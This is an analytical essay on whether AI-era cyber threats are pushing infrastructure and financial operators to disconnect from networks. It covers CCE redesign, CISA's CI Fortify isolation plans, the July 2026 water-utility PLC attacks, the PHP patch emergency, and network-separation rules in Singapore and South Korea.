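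Defenders can add tools, analysts and monitoring, but they have to keep paying for them and can never be sure of staying ahead of attackers. Steffenson argues that redesign becomes more competitive as those costs rise, because an operator pays for it once. He wants operators to identify the functions that must not fail and arrange them so that even a successful attack does limited damage. He is not asking them "to disconnect systems wholesale".

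In the decision rule, rising defence costs reduce *B* and better attackers raise *q*<sub>1</sub>, and both changes favour disconnection. Redesign reduces *L* instead. Suppose it cuts the loss from a breach by three quarters, to $500,000 for the utility and $750,000 for the town. Even with a 5% chance of a breach when connected and 1% when disconnected, disconnecting would then avoid only $50,000 a year in expected losses for the two together. The connection is worth $60,000, so both the utility and the town would be better off keeping it.

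Steffenson offers no figures to support his claim about costs, and his laboratory developed the redesign method he recommends. Redesign also has ongoing costs, since staff have to test and maintain the new safeguards. AI may also make defence cheaper, but mainly for organisations that can install fixes quickly, so his argument is stronger for water utilities than for software companies.

### Engineering the worst outcome away

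The laboratory's method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), starts from the damage an operator could not tolerate and works back to the equipment that could cause it. The team assumes that a skilled, well-funded attacker already has access to the network and every password. For example, a plant might use a programmable logic controller (PLC) to run the pump that fills a storage tank.

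1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The team decides how much damage counts as serious, for example more than $1 million, and lists events that could cause it, including accidents and natural disasters. It discards any event that an attacker could not bring about through computers. It then scores the rest as 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as duration, safety and cost. Suppose overfilling the tank would release a dangerous liquid and scores near the top.
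2. **System-of-systems analysis.** The team maps everything that affects the tank's level, including the sensor, the PLC, the operator's screen and the contractor's laptop. It looks for "unverified trust", meaning anything the plant relies on without checking. The PLC, for instance, may accept any reading that appears to come from the sensor.
3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team plans the attack as an attacker would. Someone could falsify the sensor's reading so that the pump keeps running after the tank is full. The team lists what the attacker would need, such as the PLC's program and the tank's drawings, and where they could get it.
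4. **Mitigations and protections.** The team first looks for a physical or procedural change that makes the damage impossible to cause through computers, which CCE calls a protection. If it cannot find one, it looks for mitigations, which help staff detect an attack, contain it or recover from it.

Miller and Freeman, in their guide to the fourth phase, suggest protecting such a tank with a float switch. When the liquid reaches a set height, the float rises and physically cuts the pump's power. The switch is separate from the PLC, so an attacker who controls the PLC and every screen in the plant still cannot overfill the tank. The plant can keep its remote access and live readings.

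The switch prevents only that one event. The attacker could still turn the pump off and let the tank run dry, so the team has to repeat the exercise for every event that scored highly.

### Cost, skills and old equipment

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), a full CCE exercise needs a team of 6 to 12 people for 9 to 12 months, equivalent to one or two full-time employees. At FEMA's average rate, their wages would come to about $63,000 to $167,000, not counting the laboratory's own experts or any new equipment. In the example, if the chance of a breach is 5%, redesign would save the connected utility $75,000 a year and cover those wages in roughly one to two years. At 1%, covering them would take four to eleven years. The faster payback at 5% supports Steffenson's view that AI makes redesign more worthwhile, at least for an operator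 that can spare the people.

Few small water utilities can take part in these exercises. The laboratory runs them with organisations vital to national security, and it wants engineers, operations managers and cybersecurity experts from each. A utility where two people run the whole plant has no such team, and hiring one would cost more than many of the safeguards.

Peterson (2021), a specialist in industrial security, also thinks the method spends too much effort on conventional security assessment. If a determined attacker will always get in, as the method's promoters say, he sees little point in adding controls to keep that attacker out. He himself believes that operators can make a break-in unlikely but never impossible, and that after some basic security they should often concentrate on limiting the damage. In his shorter version, they identify the worst things an attacker could cause,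 then find a way to make each less harmful. A small utility could start by asking its own plant operators, who probably know which tank must not overflow. But it would be more likely to miss a complicated attack that combined several systems.

A float switch is easier to add to old equipment than a new controller is, because the switch does not require any change to the PLC's software. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* covers existing plants as well as new ones. But staff may have to stop the process to install the switch, and they have to test it regularly, because a float stuck in the raised position would stop the pump when the tank needed filling. Miller and Freeman warn that any design change can introduce new risks, and that some organisations may lack the money or staff to make the changes.

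Some dangerous actions also have no simple physical limit. A tank should never be overfilled, so a switch can safely prevent that. But a grid operator sometimes has to cut power to one district to save the rest of the system, and a mechanical device cannot distinguish the operator's command from an attacker's.

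## Emergency isolation and the 2026 attacks on water systems

Operators that find it impractical to disconnect permanently can still prepare to run without outside connections in a crisis. CI Fortify, a programme that CISA launched on 5 May 2026, asks American operators of critical infrastructure to do this.

### What CI Fortify assumes

CISA tells operators to assume that during a conflict, their links to telephone companies, suppliers and other outside services will be unreliable, and attackers will already have some access to their operational technology (OT). Even then, an operator should be able to keep delivering its essential service in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

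Because of the second assumption, the programme covers recovery as well as isolation. Isolation stops an intruder from sending new commands, but a program the intruder left behind can still act by itself, as Stuxnet did. CISA therefore asks operators to document how their systems work, back up important files, and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. It also wants manufacturers to remove anything in their products that makes isolation or recovery harder.

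Australia runs a programme of the same name, and CISA modelled its advice on guidance that Australia published in 2025. Britain has a guide to preparing for severe cyber threats, and Canada has an initiative called CIREN. These three countries, the United States and New Zealand jointly issued the July guidance on isolating vital systems, which explains how operators should prepare.

### Six steps to an isolation plan

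The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the preparation into six steps. A company that runs high-voltage power lines might take them as follows:

1. The company lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service. The control centre's software belongs on the list, but billing probably does not.
2. It identifies customers on whom other people depend, such as hospitals and military bases, and sets a target for supplying them, for example in megawatts.
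3. It groups its equipment into zones according to how vital and how exposed each item is.
4. It maps every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' emergency access, cloud services and links to neighbouring utilities. For each connection it records the owner, the data it carries, and how long the company could manage without it.
5. It builds points at which staff can cut these connections, and removes anything inside the vital systems that depends on something outside.
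6. It writes a plan for using those points and tests it.

The second step suits some industries better than others. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can serve some customers before others when capacity is short, but that water systems are not designed to do this.

### A five-stage plan for a transmission company

The agencies illustrate the sixth step with a fictional transmission company that disconnects in stages as the danger grows. They tell operators to choose a trigger for each stage in advance but do not suggest any, so the triggers in this table are invented.

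| Stage | What the company cuts | What it keeps | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Access from office computers on site | An official warning of attacks on power companies |
| 2 | Access to OT from office computers on site | Automatic data transfers to the office | An attack on another company with the same equipment |
| 3 | All links between OT and other systems | Links to other companies' control systems | An intruder in the office network |
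| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | The most important of those links | An intruder at a neighbouring grid company |
| 5 | Every link across the boundary of the vital systems | The control centre's links to its own substations | Signs of an intruder near the vital systems |

At the first stage, engineers who used to log in from home have to travel to work. At the fifth stage, the company can no longer exchange data with neighbouring grids or with the operator that coordinates the region's power supply. The agencies tell companies to work through these effects with their partners beforehand, because one company's isolation interrupts its partners' systems.

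Temporary isolation can make sense for an operator that should normally stay connected. Disconnecting the hypothetical water utility with AI defences would have avoided an average loss of $40,000 a year (about $110 a day), but its connection was worth $60,000 a year (about $164 a day). If a hacking campaign raises the danger to more than one and a half times its usual level, the avoided loss exceeds the value of the connection, and the utility should disconnect until the campaign passes. This calculation leaves out overtime during the isolation and the yearly cost of staying prepared.

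A gradual plan also takes time to carry out. A company that waits for a new alarm and a manager's approval before each stage could easily be too late to stop intruders as fast as the AI agents in Booz Allen's laboratory. It would be safer to base the first stages on outside warnings and to let staff skip straight to the fifth. The agencies accept a gradual approach only if the company can also isolate its vital systems completely.

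### The dependencies that isolation exposes

When staff disconnect a control system from the office network, the services it gets from that network, such as log-ins, clocks and backups, can fail at different times. If an office server checks the control room's passwords, operators who are already logged in may notice nothing, but the next shift may be unable to log in. Backups stored on an office server become a problem only if a controller fails during the isolation, because the company cannot fetch the copy it needs. According to the law firm Crowell, software licences can also cause problems, since a recovery procedure may require contact with a licensing server.

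Some of these problems take weeks to appear. A clock with a cheap quartz crystal can easily be off by 20 parts per million, which adds up to about 1.7 seconds a day, or nearly a minute a month. If substations normally get the time from the internet or an office server, an afternoon's isolation test will go smoothly, but after a month of isolation engineers might be unable to tell which of two substations raised an alarm first.

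The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss dependencies. Suppose the main control centre gets its log-ins from a backup centre, which gets them from the office. If the company isolates only the main centre from the office, the test succeeds only because the backup centre is still connected. The company should also keep a printed copy of the plan somewhere secure, in case staff cannot open the electronic one.

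Even a water plant whose network is fully prepared for months of isolation could run out of supplies such as chlorine. The agencies expect that operators will have to compete for fuel, chemicals, repair engineers and specialists in cyberattacks during a crisis. They advise operators to check whether their contracts give them priority, and to arrange emergency communication with staff and any suppliers they still need.

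### Why governments launched it

The July guidance describes state-sponsored hackers, who spy on infrastructure or prepare to sabotage it in a conflict, and criminals who want ransoms. AI was not the main motive for the guidance, which does not mention it, although the Australian agency's launch notice lists advanced AI among the developments that strengthen attackers.

In the United States, the immediate worry was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Cybersecurity Dive reported that intelligence agencies had warned that China might sabotage Western infrastructure to stop the United States and its allies from interfering. A Chinese hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon indicated that preparations had already begun.

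CI Fortify is weak evidence that AI is driving operators to disconnect, because Australia's original advice came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and governments would have had good reason to give it without AI. AI strengthens the case for following the advice, because less capable groups may soon manage attacks that used to require a state's resources. AI may also make the schedule too slow. CISA expects isolation and recovery to reduce the threat "within the next few years", while AISI estimates that AI's hacking ability takes only months to double.

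### Inventories and money

Andersen told reporters at the launch that "resilience and reliability begin with planning and investing", according to CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026). Critics doubted that operators could do enough of either. Experts said that most operators lack a full picture of what their OT depends on and that spare systems are expensive, according to a summary of the article by the news aggregator daily.dev. They also said that CI Fortify repackaged familiar ideas about keeping a business running after a disaster.

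The lack of novelty is a minor criticism, since old advice can be good and still not widely followed. The missing inventories are a bigger problem because all six steps depend on them. A utility cannot cut a connection it does not know about, so a forgotten modem would stay online through all five stages of the plan.

CISA is responding mainly with practical help. It has begun pilot assessments of whether individual operators could run in isolation, and its regional offices will play a large part in them. Those offices have lost many people to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. CISA has permission to hire 329 employees and says the regional teams are a priority, but the new staff would have to cover every kind of infrastructure, including about 50,000 community water systems.

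The July guidance also partly addresses cost. The agencies describe the work as a series of small gains, so an operator that can afford only the fourth step still benefits from finding its connections. They concede that complete isolation may be impossible at sites that are far apart or need the internet to function. They advise operators of such sites to strengthen the boundary around their OT and prepare to rebuild vital systems quickly. Small utilities would still need outside money for a second set of switches.

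### The July attacks

Attackers targeted the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, according to the security company LevelBlue. The attacks soon spread to other states. By 1 August, Michigan had found nine affected systems, and South Dakota reported trouble at a wastewater pumping station.

Many of the victims' programmable logic controllers (PLCs) were "connected directly to a cellular modem", according to a CISA statement quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Anyone on the internet who found the modem's address could therefore try to reach the controller behind it. A 30 July notice from the FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), describes what the attackers did next to two Rockwell Automation models,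 the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400.

The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords. A utility's monitoring software could then no longer reach its controller at the old address, and staff who located the controller would not have the password. Some utilities lost only their readings, while others lost control of equipment. At least one organisation also found changes to the programs on its controllers after noticing that the instructions differed between sites.

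The attackers had, in effect, isolated the utilities from their own pumps. The harm depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand, which CI Fortify asks operators to practise. CISA reported "sustained manual operations" and boil-water notices. Utilities issue these notices when pipes lose pressure, because untreated groundwater can then seep in. Some sites also flooded.

The best-described cases are in Minnesota. In Braham, attackers disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the city's well and treatment plant (Cheek, 2026, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*). According to Forescout, the attack in Plymouth affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, all of which used cellular connections. The security news site Breached.company reported that Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency. No city in the state reported a decline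 in water quality.

The FBI and EPA said the campaign had targeted utilities in at least seven states. An ABC News report raised the number of states to at least 12, a figure that Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* added on 4 August. In late August CISA said that more than 100 systems had been targeted nationwide. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* calls these utilities, but CISA counted internet-exposed systems, and one utility can own several. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

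### The call to disconnect

On 30 July CISA urged operators to take exposed PLCs and other OT off the internet "as soon as possible". It warned even well-run utilities to check for modems that a supplier or contractor had installed. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes the instructions for finding exposed equipment that CISA issued on 21 August.

The agencies were asking for the mildest form of disconnection. The FBI and EPA also list private APNs, which are closed mobile networks, among the ways to protect cellular links, but attackers reached the smaller Polish heating plant through one. A utility that moves its modems to a private APN should make sure the telephone company blocks connected devices from contacting each other.

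Contractors may also have unknowingly helped the campaign spread. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from third parties, so an attacker who learned how to get into one could use the same method on the contractor's other customers. A contractor that corrected its standard setup could also protect many utilities at once.

Some victims disconnected their systems. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff at the water plants isolated affected systems. Plymouth disconnected the cellular equipment at its water towers and several pumping stations, according to the security company Cyware.

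How long a utility would have been isolated before the attacks in Minnesota depends on which warning it acted on. US agencies first warned on 7 April that Iran-linked hackers were attacking exposed Rockwell controllers. On 22 July, four days before the attacks, they expanded the warning to cover Siemens and Schneider Electric devices. A utility that disconnected on the second warning would have been isolated for four days when the attacks came, while one that disconnected on the first would have been isolated for 110. That is within CI Fortify's "weeks to months" but hard to sustain with a small staff. Permanently removing an exposed PLC from the public internet is much easier than guessing which warning to act on.

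### Who was responsible, and whether they used AI

Investigators had not publicly attributed the attacks by late August. In *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, Jones (2026) reported on 20 August that groups linked to Iran were suspected. A week later, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still called the attribution uncertain. Forescout found the methods and devices similar to those in the agencies' warnings about Iran-linked hackers but knew of no confirmed connection.

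Later research strengthened the suspicion. On 30 November, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, published a study of CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group that has targeted American water utilities. ThreatRoundup summarises the study in *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The group spent 18 months assembling more than 65 rented servers, some with legitimate engineering software, so that its traffic looked like an engineer's normal work. It reached controllers that were open to the internet, without needing a previously unknown flaw. The study shows that the group could have carried out the July attacks but does not prove that it did.

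Public evidence that the July attackers used AI is thin. Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor Forescout's analysis mentions it. The attackers had little need for AI, because changing the settings of a controller exposed through a neglected modem requires the right software and some familiarity with the device. AI could still have helped them sort through targets or write scripts, and a reconfigured PLC would look the same whether a person or a model had written the commands. The August advisory on Siemens controllers does describe AI-written scripts, but it concerns a separate campaign.

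### Did other operators disconnect?

Counts of exposed devices are the most direct test of whether attacks persuade operators to disconnect. Censys, Shodan and Shadowserver do not appear to have published a count that compares the same devices before the July campaign and some months afterwards. The closest available figures cover exposed Rockwell devices in 2026.

| Date | Scanning service | Worldwide | United States |
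|---|---|---|---|
| April | Censys | 5,219 | 3,891 |
| June | Shodan | 4,169 | Not given |
| 30 July | Censys | 4,148 | 2,945 |
| 3 August | Shodan | 4,407 | 2,844 |

*Censys finds 5,219 devices exposed to attacks by Iranian APTs* (Paganini, 2026) is the source of the first worldwide figure, and Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) is the source of the third. The two Shodan counts come from Forescout.

Between April and 30 July, the Censys count fell by 21% worldwide and 24% in the United States. Nearly all of that period came before the attacks in Minnesota, so the attacks cannot be the main cause of the fall. It could be a response to the agencies' April warning about Rockwell controllers. The Shodan count rose by about 6% between June and 3 August. A week is too short for many utilities to replace their modems, and the rise may only reflect which devices were online when Shodan scanned.

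Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, explains that such comparisons are unreliable because many exposed controllers go offline and return as their cellular links fail and recover. A single search in Flare's study found 1,512 Rockwell devices in the United States, but searches over a month found 2,810. The Censys count could therefore have dropped because operators fixed the problem or because some devices happened to be offline.

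The counts also include some honeypots, which researchers set up to attract and study attackers. At least 57 of the devices in Flare's own data were honeypots, identifiable by their shared serial numbers. The counts also include some sites more than once, because those sites have several devices. Cheek estimates that the 2,945 American hosts in the July Censys count represent about 1,900 installations.

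A better test would follow the same devices for several months before and after an attack, and compare water utilities' controllers with similar ones elsewhere. A scanning company could do this because devices rarely change their internet address. Only 28 of the 2,623 that Cheek could identify by model and serial number did so during the study. A device that stayed offline for three months would be much stronger evidence of disconnection than one that missed a single scan.

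Forescout found that the number of Rockwell controllers exposed to the internet fell by 47% between March 2020 and June 2026. Rockwell had told customers several times not to connect these devices directly to the internet. The warnings may have worked slowly, though some owners may also have replaced old equipment for other reasons.

Exposure of industrial equipment as a whole shows no such decline. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, Umbelino (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found about 170,000 exposed addresses a month across 13 common industrial protocols for most of 2025. The total had peaked in January, and an earlier rise towards 200,000 had stopped. In Belgium, however, exposure fell by 42% for one widely used protocol and by 50% for another. Umbelino considers these falls consistent with a deliberate clean-up, although exposure there rose by 80% for a protocol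 used in building controls.

Censys published a global total of about 134,000 hosts in the autumn, but that figure is an average for early 2026, so it cannot show how operators reacted to the July attacks. Geller observed that hacking campaigns had barely reduced exposure. He was probably referring mostly to earlier campaigns, but his observation is still a reason to doubt that the July attacks changed much outside the utilities they hit.

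### A reported shutdown in Britain

*The Telegraph* blamed Iran-backed hackers for a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, but few details are public. If attackers forced the plant to stop generating, the attack did more serious damage than most of those in Minnesota. If staff stopped it while they checked the controls, the case would be closer to an emergency isolation in which the plant could not keep running.

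Unit 42's study makes an Iranian connection more plausible, since ThreatRoundup lists the British energy sector among CyberAv3ngers' targets, but this does not identify the plant or establish who attacked it. The press report also does not show that AI played a part. Until the plant's operator or a British agency gives a detailed account, the case supports only the conclusion that a power station can be out of service for days without the wider electricity supply failing.

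### The PHP emergency

Operators of ordinary websites faced a similar choice in October 2026. PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, had two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). AI led to disconnection more clearly here than in the cases of CI Fortify or the water attacks, because it helped find the flaws and the fear that attackers would use it added to the urgency.

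A website can be isolated only briefly, since its purpose is to let people in. The owners could accept this because they could reopen after installing the fix. A water plant that updates its controllers once a year could spend months in isolation waiting for a patch.

The closures may have been unnecessary. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). However, there may have been few mass attacks because so many owners closed or patched their sites quickly. Owners had to decide before they could know whether closing was necessary, and a few hours offline was much less harmful than a break-in.

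## Compulsory network separation in Singapore and South Korea

Singapore and South Korea made disconnection compulsory for some organisations years before 2026, when American water utilities could choose whether to disconnect. Singapore cut its civil servants' work computers off from the web, and extended the policy after a large theft of medical data. South Korea required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, but its regulator decided in 2026 to phase out the rule, largely because of AI.

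### Singapore's web ban

Singapore's government began cutting web access on civil servants' computers in 2016, and by 2017 the policy covered about 100,000 machines. The purpose was to guard against cyberattacks, according to SHINE's *Singapore disconnects health care computers from the Internet after cyber attack*. Malware often enters an office computer through an infected web page and later uses the web to collect instructions or send out stolen files, and removing web access blocks both routes.

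Officials could still browse on their own phones and laptops or on separate devices provided by their agencies. Switching between devices takes time. If each of 100,000 people spent five minutes a working day on it (an invented figure), the government would lose about 8,300 hours a day, the working time of roughly 1,000 full-time employees. Staff in a hurry may also move documents to the connected device, where they are easier to steal.

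The policy did not at first cover public healthcare. In June 2018, hackers stole the personal data of more than 1.5 million patients of the healthcare group SingHealth, and records of the prime minister's prescriptions. By late July the government had disconnected staff computers at public healthcare centres from the internet. Teo Chee Hean, then deputy prime minister, said the government "could, and should, have" done this earlier, but did not explain why it had not. The health ministry warned of some inconvenience for patients and staff because some systems needed the internet.

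Teo said that separation would have disrupted the "cyber kill-chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. This is plausible because the hackers had to get the records out. But the theft does not prove that separation protected the rest of the public sector, because the hackers may have chosen SingHealth for its medical records and ignored ministries that had none.

The measures Singapore set out in August 2018 also allowed one-way links and secure gateways, so it did not impose the same ban on every critical sector.

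### South Korea's rule for finance

In 2013 a cyberattack paralysed the computers of several South Korean banks and broadcasters. The government responded with the network separation rule. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) dates the rule to 2013, while *AI 보안 위협과 금융 망분리 제도의 딜레마*, by the lawyer 강 (2026), dates its introduction to the end of 2014.

The Investor describes the rule as a physical barrier between business networks that use the internet and internal systems that hold customer and transaction data. According to 강, firms could also separate the networks logically, which gives weaker protection.

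Neither arrangement air-gaps a bank, because some of its systems have to be reachable from the internet so that customers can use its website and app and loan agents can check applications online. Many of those systems need customer data.

### Two years of exceptions

In August 2024 the regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), announced a plan to relax the rule. Its then chairman, Kim Byoung-hwan, said existing regulations had been "isolating Korea from the rest of the world", as Shin (2024) reported in *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing*. Under the plan, firms could apply to connect outside AI models such as ChatGPT to their internal networks through a regulatory sandbox, which waives rules for approved projects. They could also use pseudonymised personal data, in which codes replace names, if the overseas provider accepted supervision by the Korean authorities.

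The plan also let firms use cloud software more widely, where previously they could use it only for less important work such as managing documents. By January 2026, 32 firms had received permission to use 85 cloud programs, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026). The commission considered this enough experience to stop approving each program individually.

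A general exemption for cloud software took effect on 20 April 2026, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026). It excludes personal identification and credit information. Under the exemption, the Financial Security Institute, a specialist body for the industry, must screen each program first, and firms must control the devices that use it and check their own compliance every six months.

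Until then, the main purpose of relaxing the rule had been to make office work more efficient. That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. On 22 May the FSC met security chiefs from large financial firms to discuss such models, and decided to relax the rule immediately for firms that wanted to use AI to defend themselves.

According to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026), the 49 firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 regular staff could apply for a one-year no-action letter, in which the regulator promises not to penalise conduct that would otherwise break the rule. Experts would assess applicants' security and their ability to use AI. Successful firms could connect only to use AI to look for flaws and to run cloud-based security tools. They would also have to add other safeguards and tell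 the government what they learned about the threat.

The FSC planned to admit about ten firms first, another 10 to 20 in August and September, and the rest by the end of the year. Shinhan, Hana, Woori and KakaoBank were in the first group, according to 이데일리's *금융위, 신한·하나·우리·카뱅 등 10개사 망분리 완화…AI 활용 허용* (2026). The Financial Security Institute offered to check up to 17 other firms for weaknesses by July, even if they had no exemption.

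The FSC also planned to reduce or waive penalties for minor outages caused by urgent security patches if the firm restored service quickly and protected its customers. A bank that expects a fine for every outage has a reason to delay patching, so this change may help even firms that stay fully separated.

In September the FSC lowered the size requirements and opened the scheme to electronic payment companies, which raised the number of eligible firms to 75. It planned to choose 15 of them for the second round and issue their letters in October, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026). In The Korea Times' *Chief regulator says efforts underway to ease network separation rules*, the FSC's new chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said he aimed to ease the rule fully within the year for firms with strong AI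 security.

### Does defence against AI need a connection?

The strongest AI models run on their developers' computers. To have one examine its software, a bank must send the code out and receive the results, which strict separation prevents. Supporters of relaxing the rule argue that AI can search enormous amounts of code for flaws before attackers find them. A security official at a large commercial bank told the Asia Business Daily that relaxing the rule was essential for analysing how attackers might use AI. 강 finds it ironic that the financial sector's safest barrier now hinders its defence against AI.

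Firms also complain about losing cloud services that their foreign competitors use. Under the rule for deciding when to disconnect, such losses are a reason to keep the connection because they raise its value. But the FSC relied in May on the claim that the connection makes a bank safer, and these losses are not evidence of that.

That claim is stronger for some defensive tasks than for others.

| Task | What has to cross the boundary | Can the internal network stay separate? |
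|---|---|---|
| Testing a public website with AI | Nothing from the internal network | Yes. The tool can run on an outside computer |
| Searching the bank's code for flaws | A copy of the code goes out and the results come back | Yes, if staff move the copy to a separate workspace |
| Detecting intruders with a cloud service | A constant flow of activity records goes out | Largely, if a data diode carries the records |
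| Letting a cloud service block intruders | Records go out and commands come in | No |

A bank could also run an open-weight model inside its internal network, without sending its code to anyone, but the results would probably be weaker. In Frenos' tests of attack planning, the best open-weight model succeeded much less often than the best models overall, and a similar gap may exist in defence.

The argument therefore supports narrow connections for particular jobs more than abolishing separation. Only the last task in the table clearly needs a two-way link to the internal network. That task may also be the most valuable during an attack by fast AI agents, because staff could take too long to respond.

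Critics accept that AI can help but worry about the new connections. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Park that separation had helped stop intrusions from spreading to critical financial systems. Hwang thinks each new connection gives hackers another opportunity, so regulators should vary the level of separation according to how important the systems and data are. Hwang also thinks regulators should focus less on setting a deadline and more on examining each firm's controls and outside links.

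An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a bank has 20 systems that face the internet, each with a 2% chance of a break-in during a year. An intruder in any of them has a 1% chance of crossing into the core network, which handles customers' transactions. Each year, the bank then has a 33% chance of at least one break-in and about a 0.4% chance of an intruder reaching the core.

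The bank connects to an outside AI model, which helps it halve the risk at each of the 20 systems. But the connection gives attackers a 0.5% chance of reaching the core directly. The chance of any break-in falls to 19%, while the chance that somebody reaches the core, the worst kind of incident, rises to about 0.7%. If the bank's engineers can keep the risk from the new connection below 0.2%, both chances fall.

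South Korea's public sector already has a graded system of the kind Hwang recommends. Under the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), government bodies classify data as high, medium or low importance and permit different connections for each level, as 방 (2026) explains in *망분리 빗장 푸는 금융권…보안 초점, ‘망’넘어 ‘사람’으로*. The exemption for cloud software makes a similar distinction by excluding personal data.

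### The autumn breaches

Shinhan Bank confirmed a data breach on 30 September, before the FSC had chosen the firms for its second round. Other banks soon reported attacks. *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) gives the losses in the table. *업무망 전수점검⋯은행권 인증·접근통제 '수술'* (이, 2026) adds details of the systems the attackers used.

| Bank | System attacked | Reported loss |
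|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | Service where loan agents check applications | Data on about 25,000 customers |
| KB Kookmin | Mobile system for employees | Data on 119 customers |
| Hana | Sales support system | Data on 89 customers |
| BNK Busan | Web page for its staff's mobile sales system | Data on 11 outsourced workers |
| Woori and NH NongHyup | Not specified | None found |

The stolen Shinhan data included customers' incomes and borrowing limits. At Hana, the attacker obtained national registration numbers, which criminals can use to impersonate customers.

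Investigators suspected that AI had made the campaign faster. Korean media reported that a server used against Shinhan had a page titled, in Chinese, "AI autonomous penetration testing console". This suggested a link to ARTEX AI, a freely available program that uses a language model to test systems for weaknesses. The attackers may have used the server for credential stuffing, in which a program tries passwords stolen from other services. Credential stuffing long predates language models, so the page title does not show how much AI helped the attackers. Regulators also found that several firms had been attacked from the same addresses, which fits an automated campaign whether or not it used AI.

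By 3 November the authorities knew of 40 incidents at 37 companies, including banks, insurers and cryptocurrency businesses. Attackers had exposed more than 473,000 records and stolen at least 1 billion won, according to FSC figures reported by Park. The four banks in the table that lost data account for only about 5% of those records, so early accounts of how the attackers got in cover a small part of the total.

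Some attackers reportedly bypassed physical network separation by entering through contractors' networks. 손 (2026), in *망 분리 완화 멈춰 선 韓금융권…해외는 감독체재 재정비*, calls this route a "side door" but does not name a firm they entered this way. The claim is plausible, but the better-documented cases involve web services that banks had built for loan agents and their own staff.

### Failure of the rule, or a reason to keep it?

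Both supporters and critics of network separation cited the breaches as evidence. An industry source told 손 that separation had failed to provide watertight security so often that some people wanted to abolish it. Others thought it had kept the attackers away from the most important financial data.

The reports from early October support the second view more than the first. 박 (2026), in *핵심망 지켜도 안심 못한다…외곽 시스템이 보안 '약한 고리'*, found that attackers had taken personal data from systems around the core networks that handle online and mobile banking, but found no sign that they had broken into the core networks themselves. The rule could not have kept loan agents off a website built for them, so the theft is evidence of weak login checks more than of a failure of network separation.

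But the core may have been untouched because the attackers wanted only personal data and never tried to go further. To show that separation worked, investigators would need evidence that an intruder had tried to cross into the core and failed. Some attackers did more than copy records, since at least 1 billion won was stolen, but the published total does not show which systems they used.

The breaches are also awkward for supporters of AI defence. Shinhan, Hana and Woori had all joined the first round of exemptions, but Shinhan and Hana still lost data, while Woori apparently lost none, according to 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*. Three banks are too few to show whether the exemptions helped. The two that lost data may not have used AI to check the systems that attackers later entered. If they did, the tools missed the weakness or the banks did not fix it in time.

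Some banks first responded by disconnecting systems. Hana blocked outside access to its sales support system, and BNK Busan did the same for the affected web page. Hana also planned to use AI tools to check its other exposed services, and KB Kookmin had testers attack its systems to find similar weaknesses.

The FSC's reaction was inconsistent. On 4 October its chairman called for AI defences to be built quickly, and a senior official said the separation rule had little direct connection with the leaks but still needed relaxing. Two days later the FSC postponed its planned 7 October announcement of the firms for the second round so that it could look more closely at firms' security. Supporters of separation argued that banks should first deal with neglected web pages, such as those for loan agents.

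Closer checks were justified because a firm that has not secured its existing connections is badly placed to add another. 오 (2026), in *10월 해킹 대란이 남긴 질문…왜 잇따라 뚫렸나*, reported that nearly a quarter of financial firms (130 of 555) had inadequate security.

### A phased replacement

On 5 November Lee Eog-weon announced that a task force would plan how to replace the rule with a security system based on AI. The task force includes the intelligence service, the science ministry, financial regulators, outside experts and company executives. It is due to finish the plan in the first quarter of 2027. Firms that can manage the risks better will be able to move first, and the temporary exemptions will continue separately.

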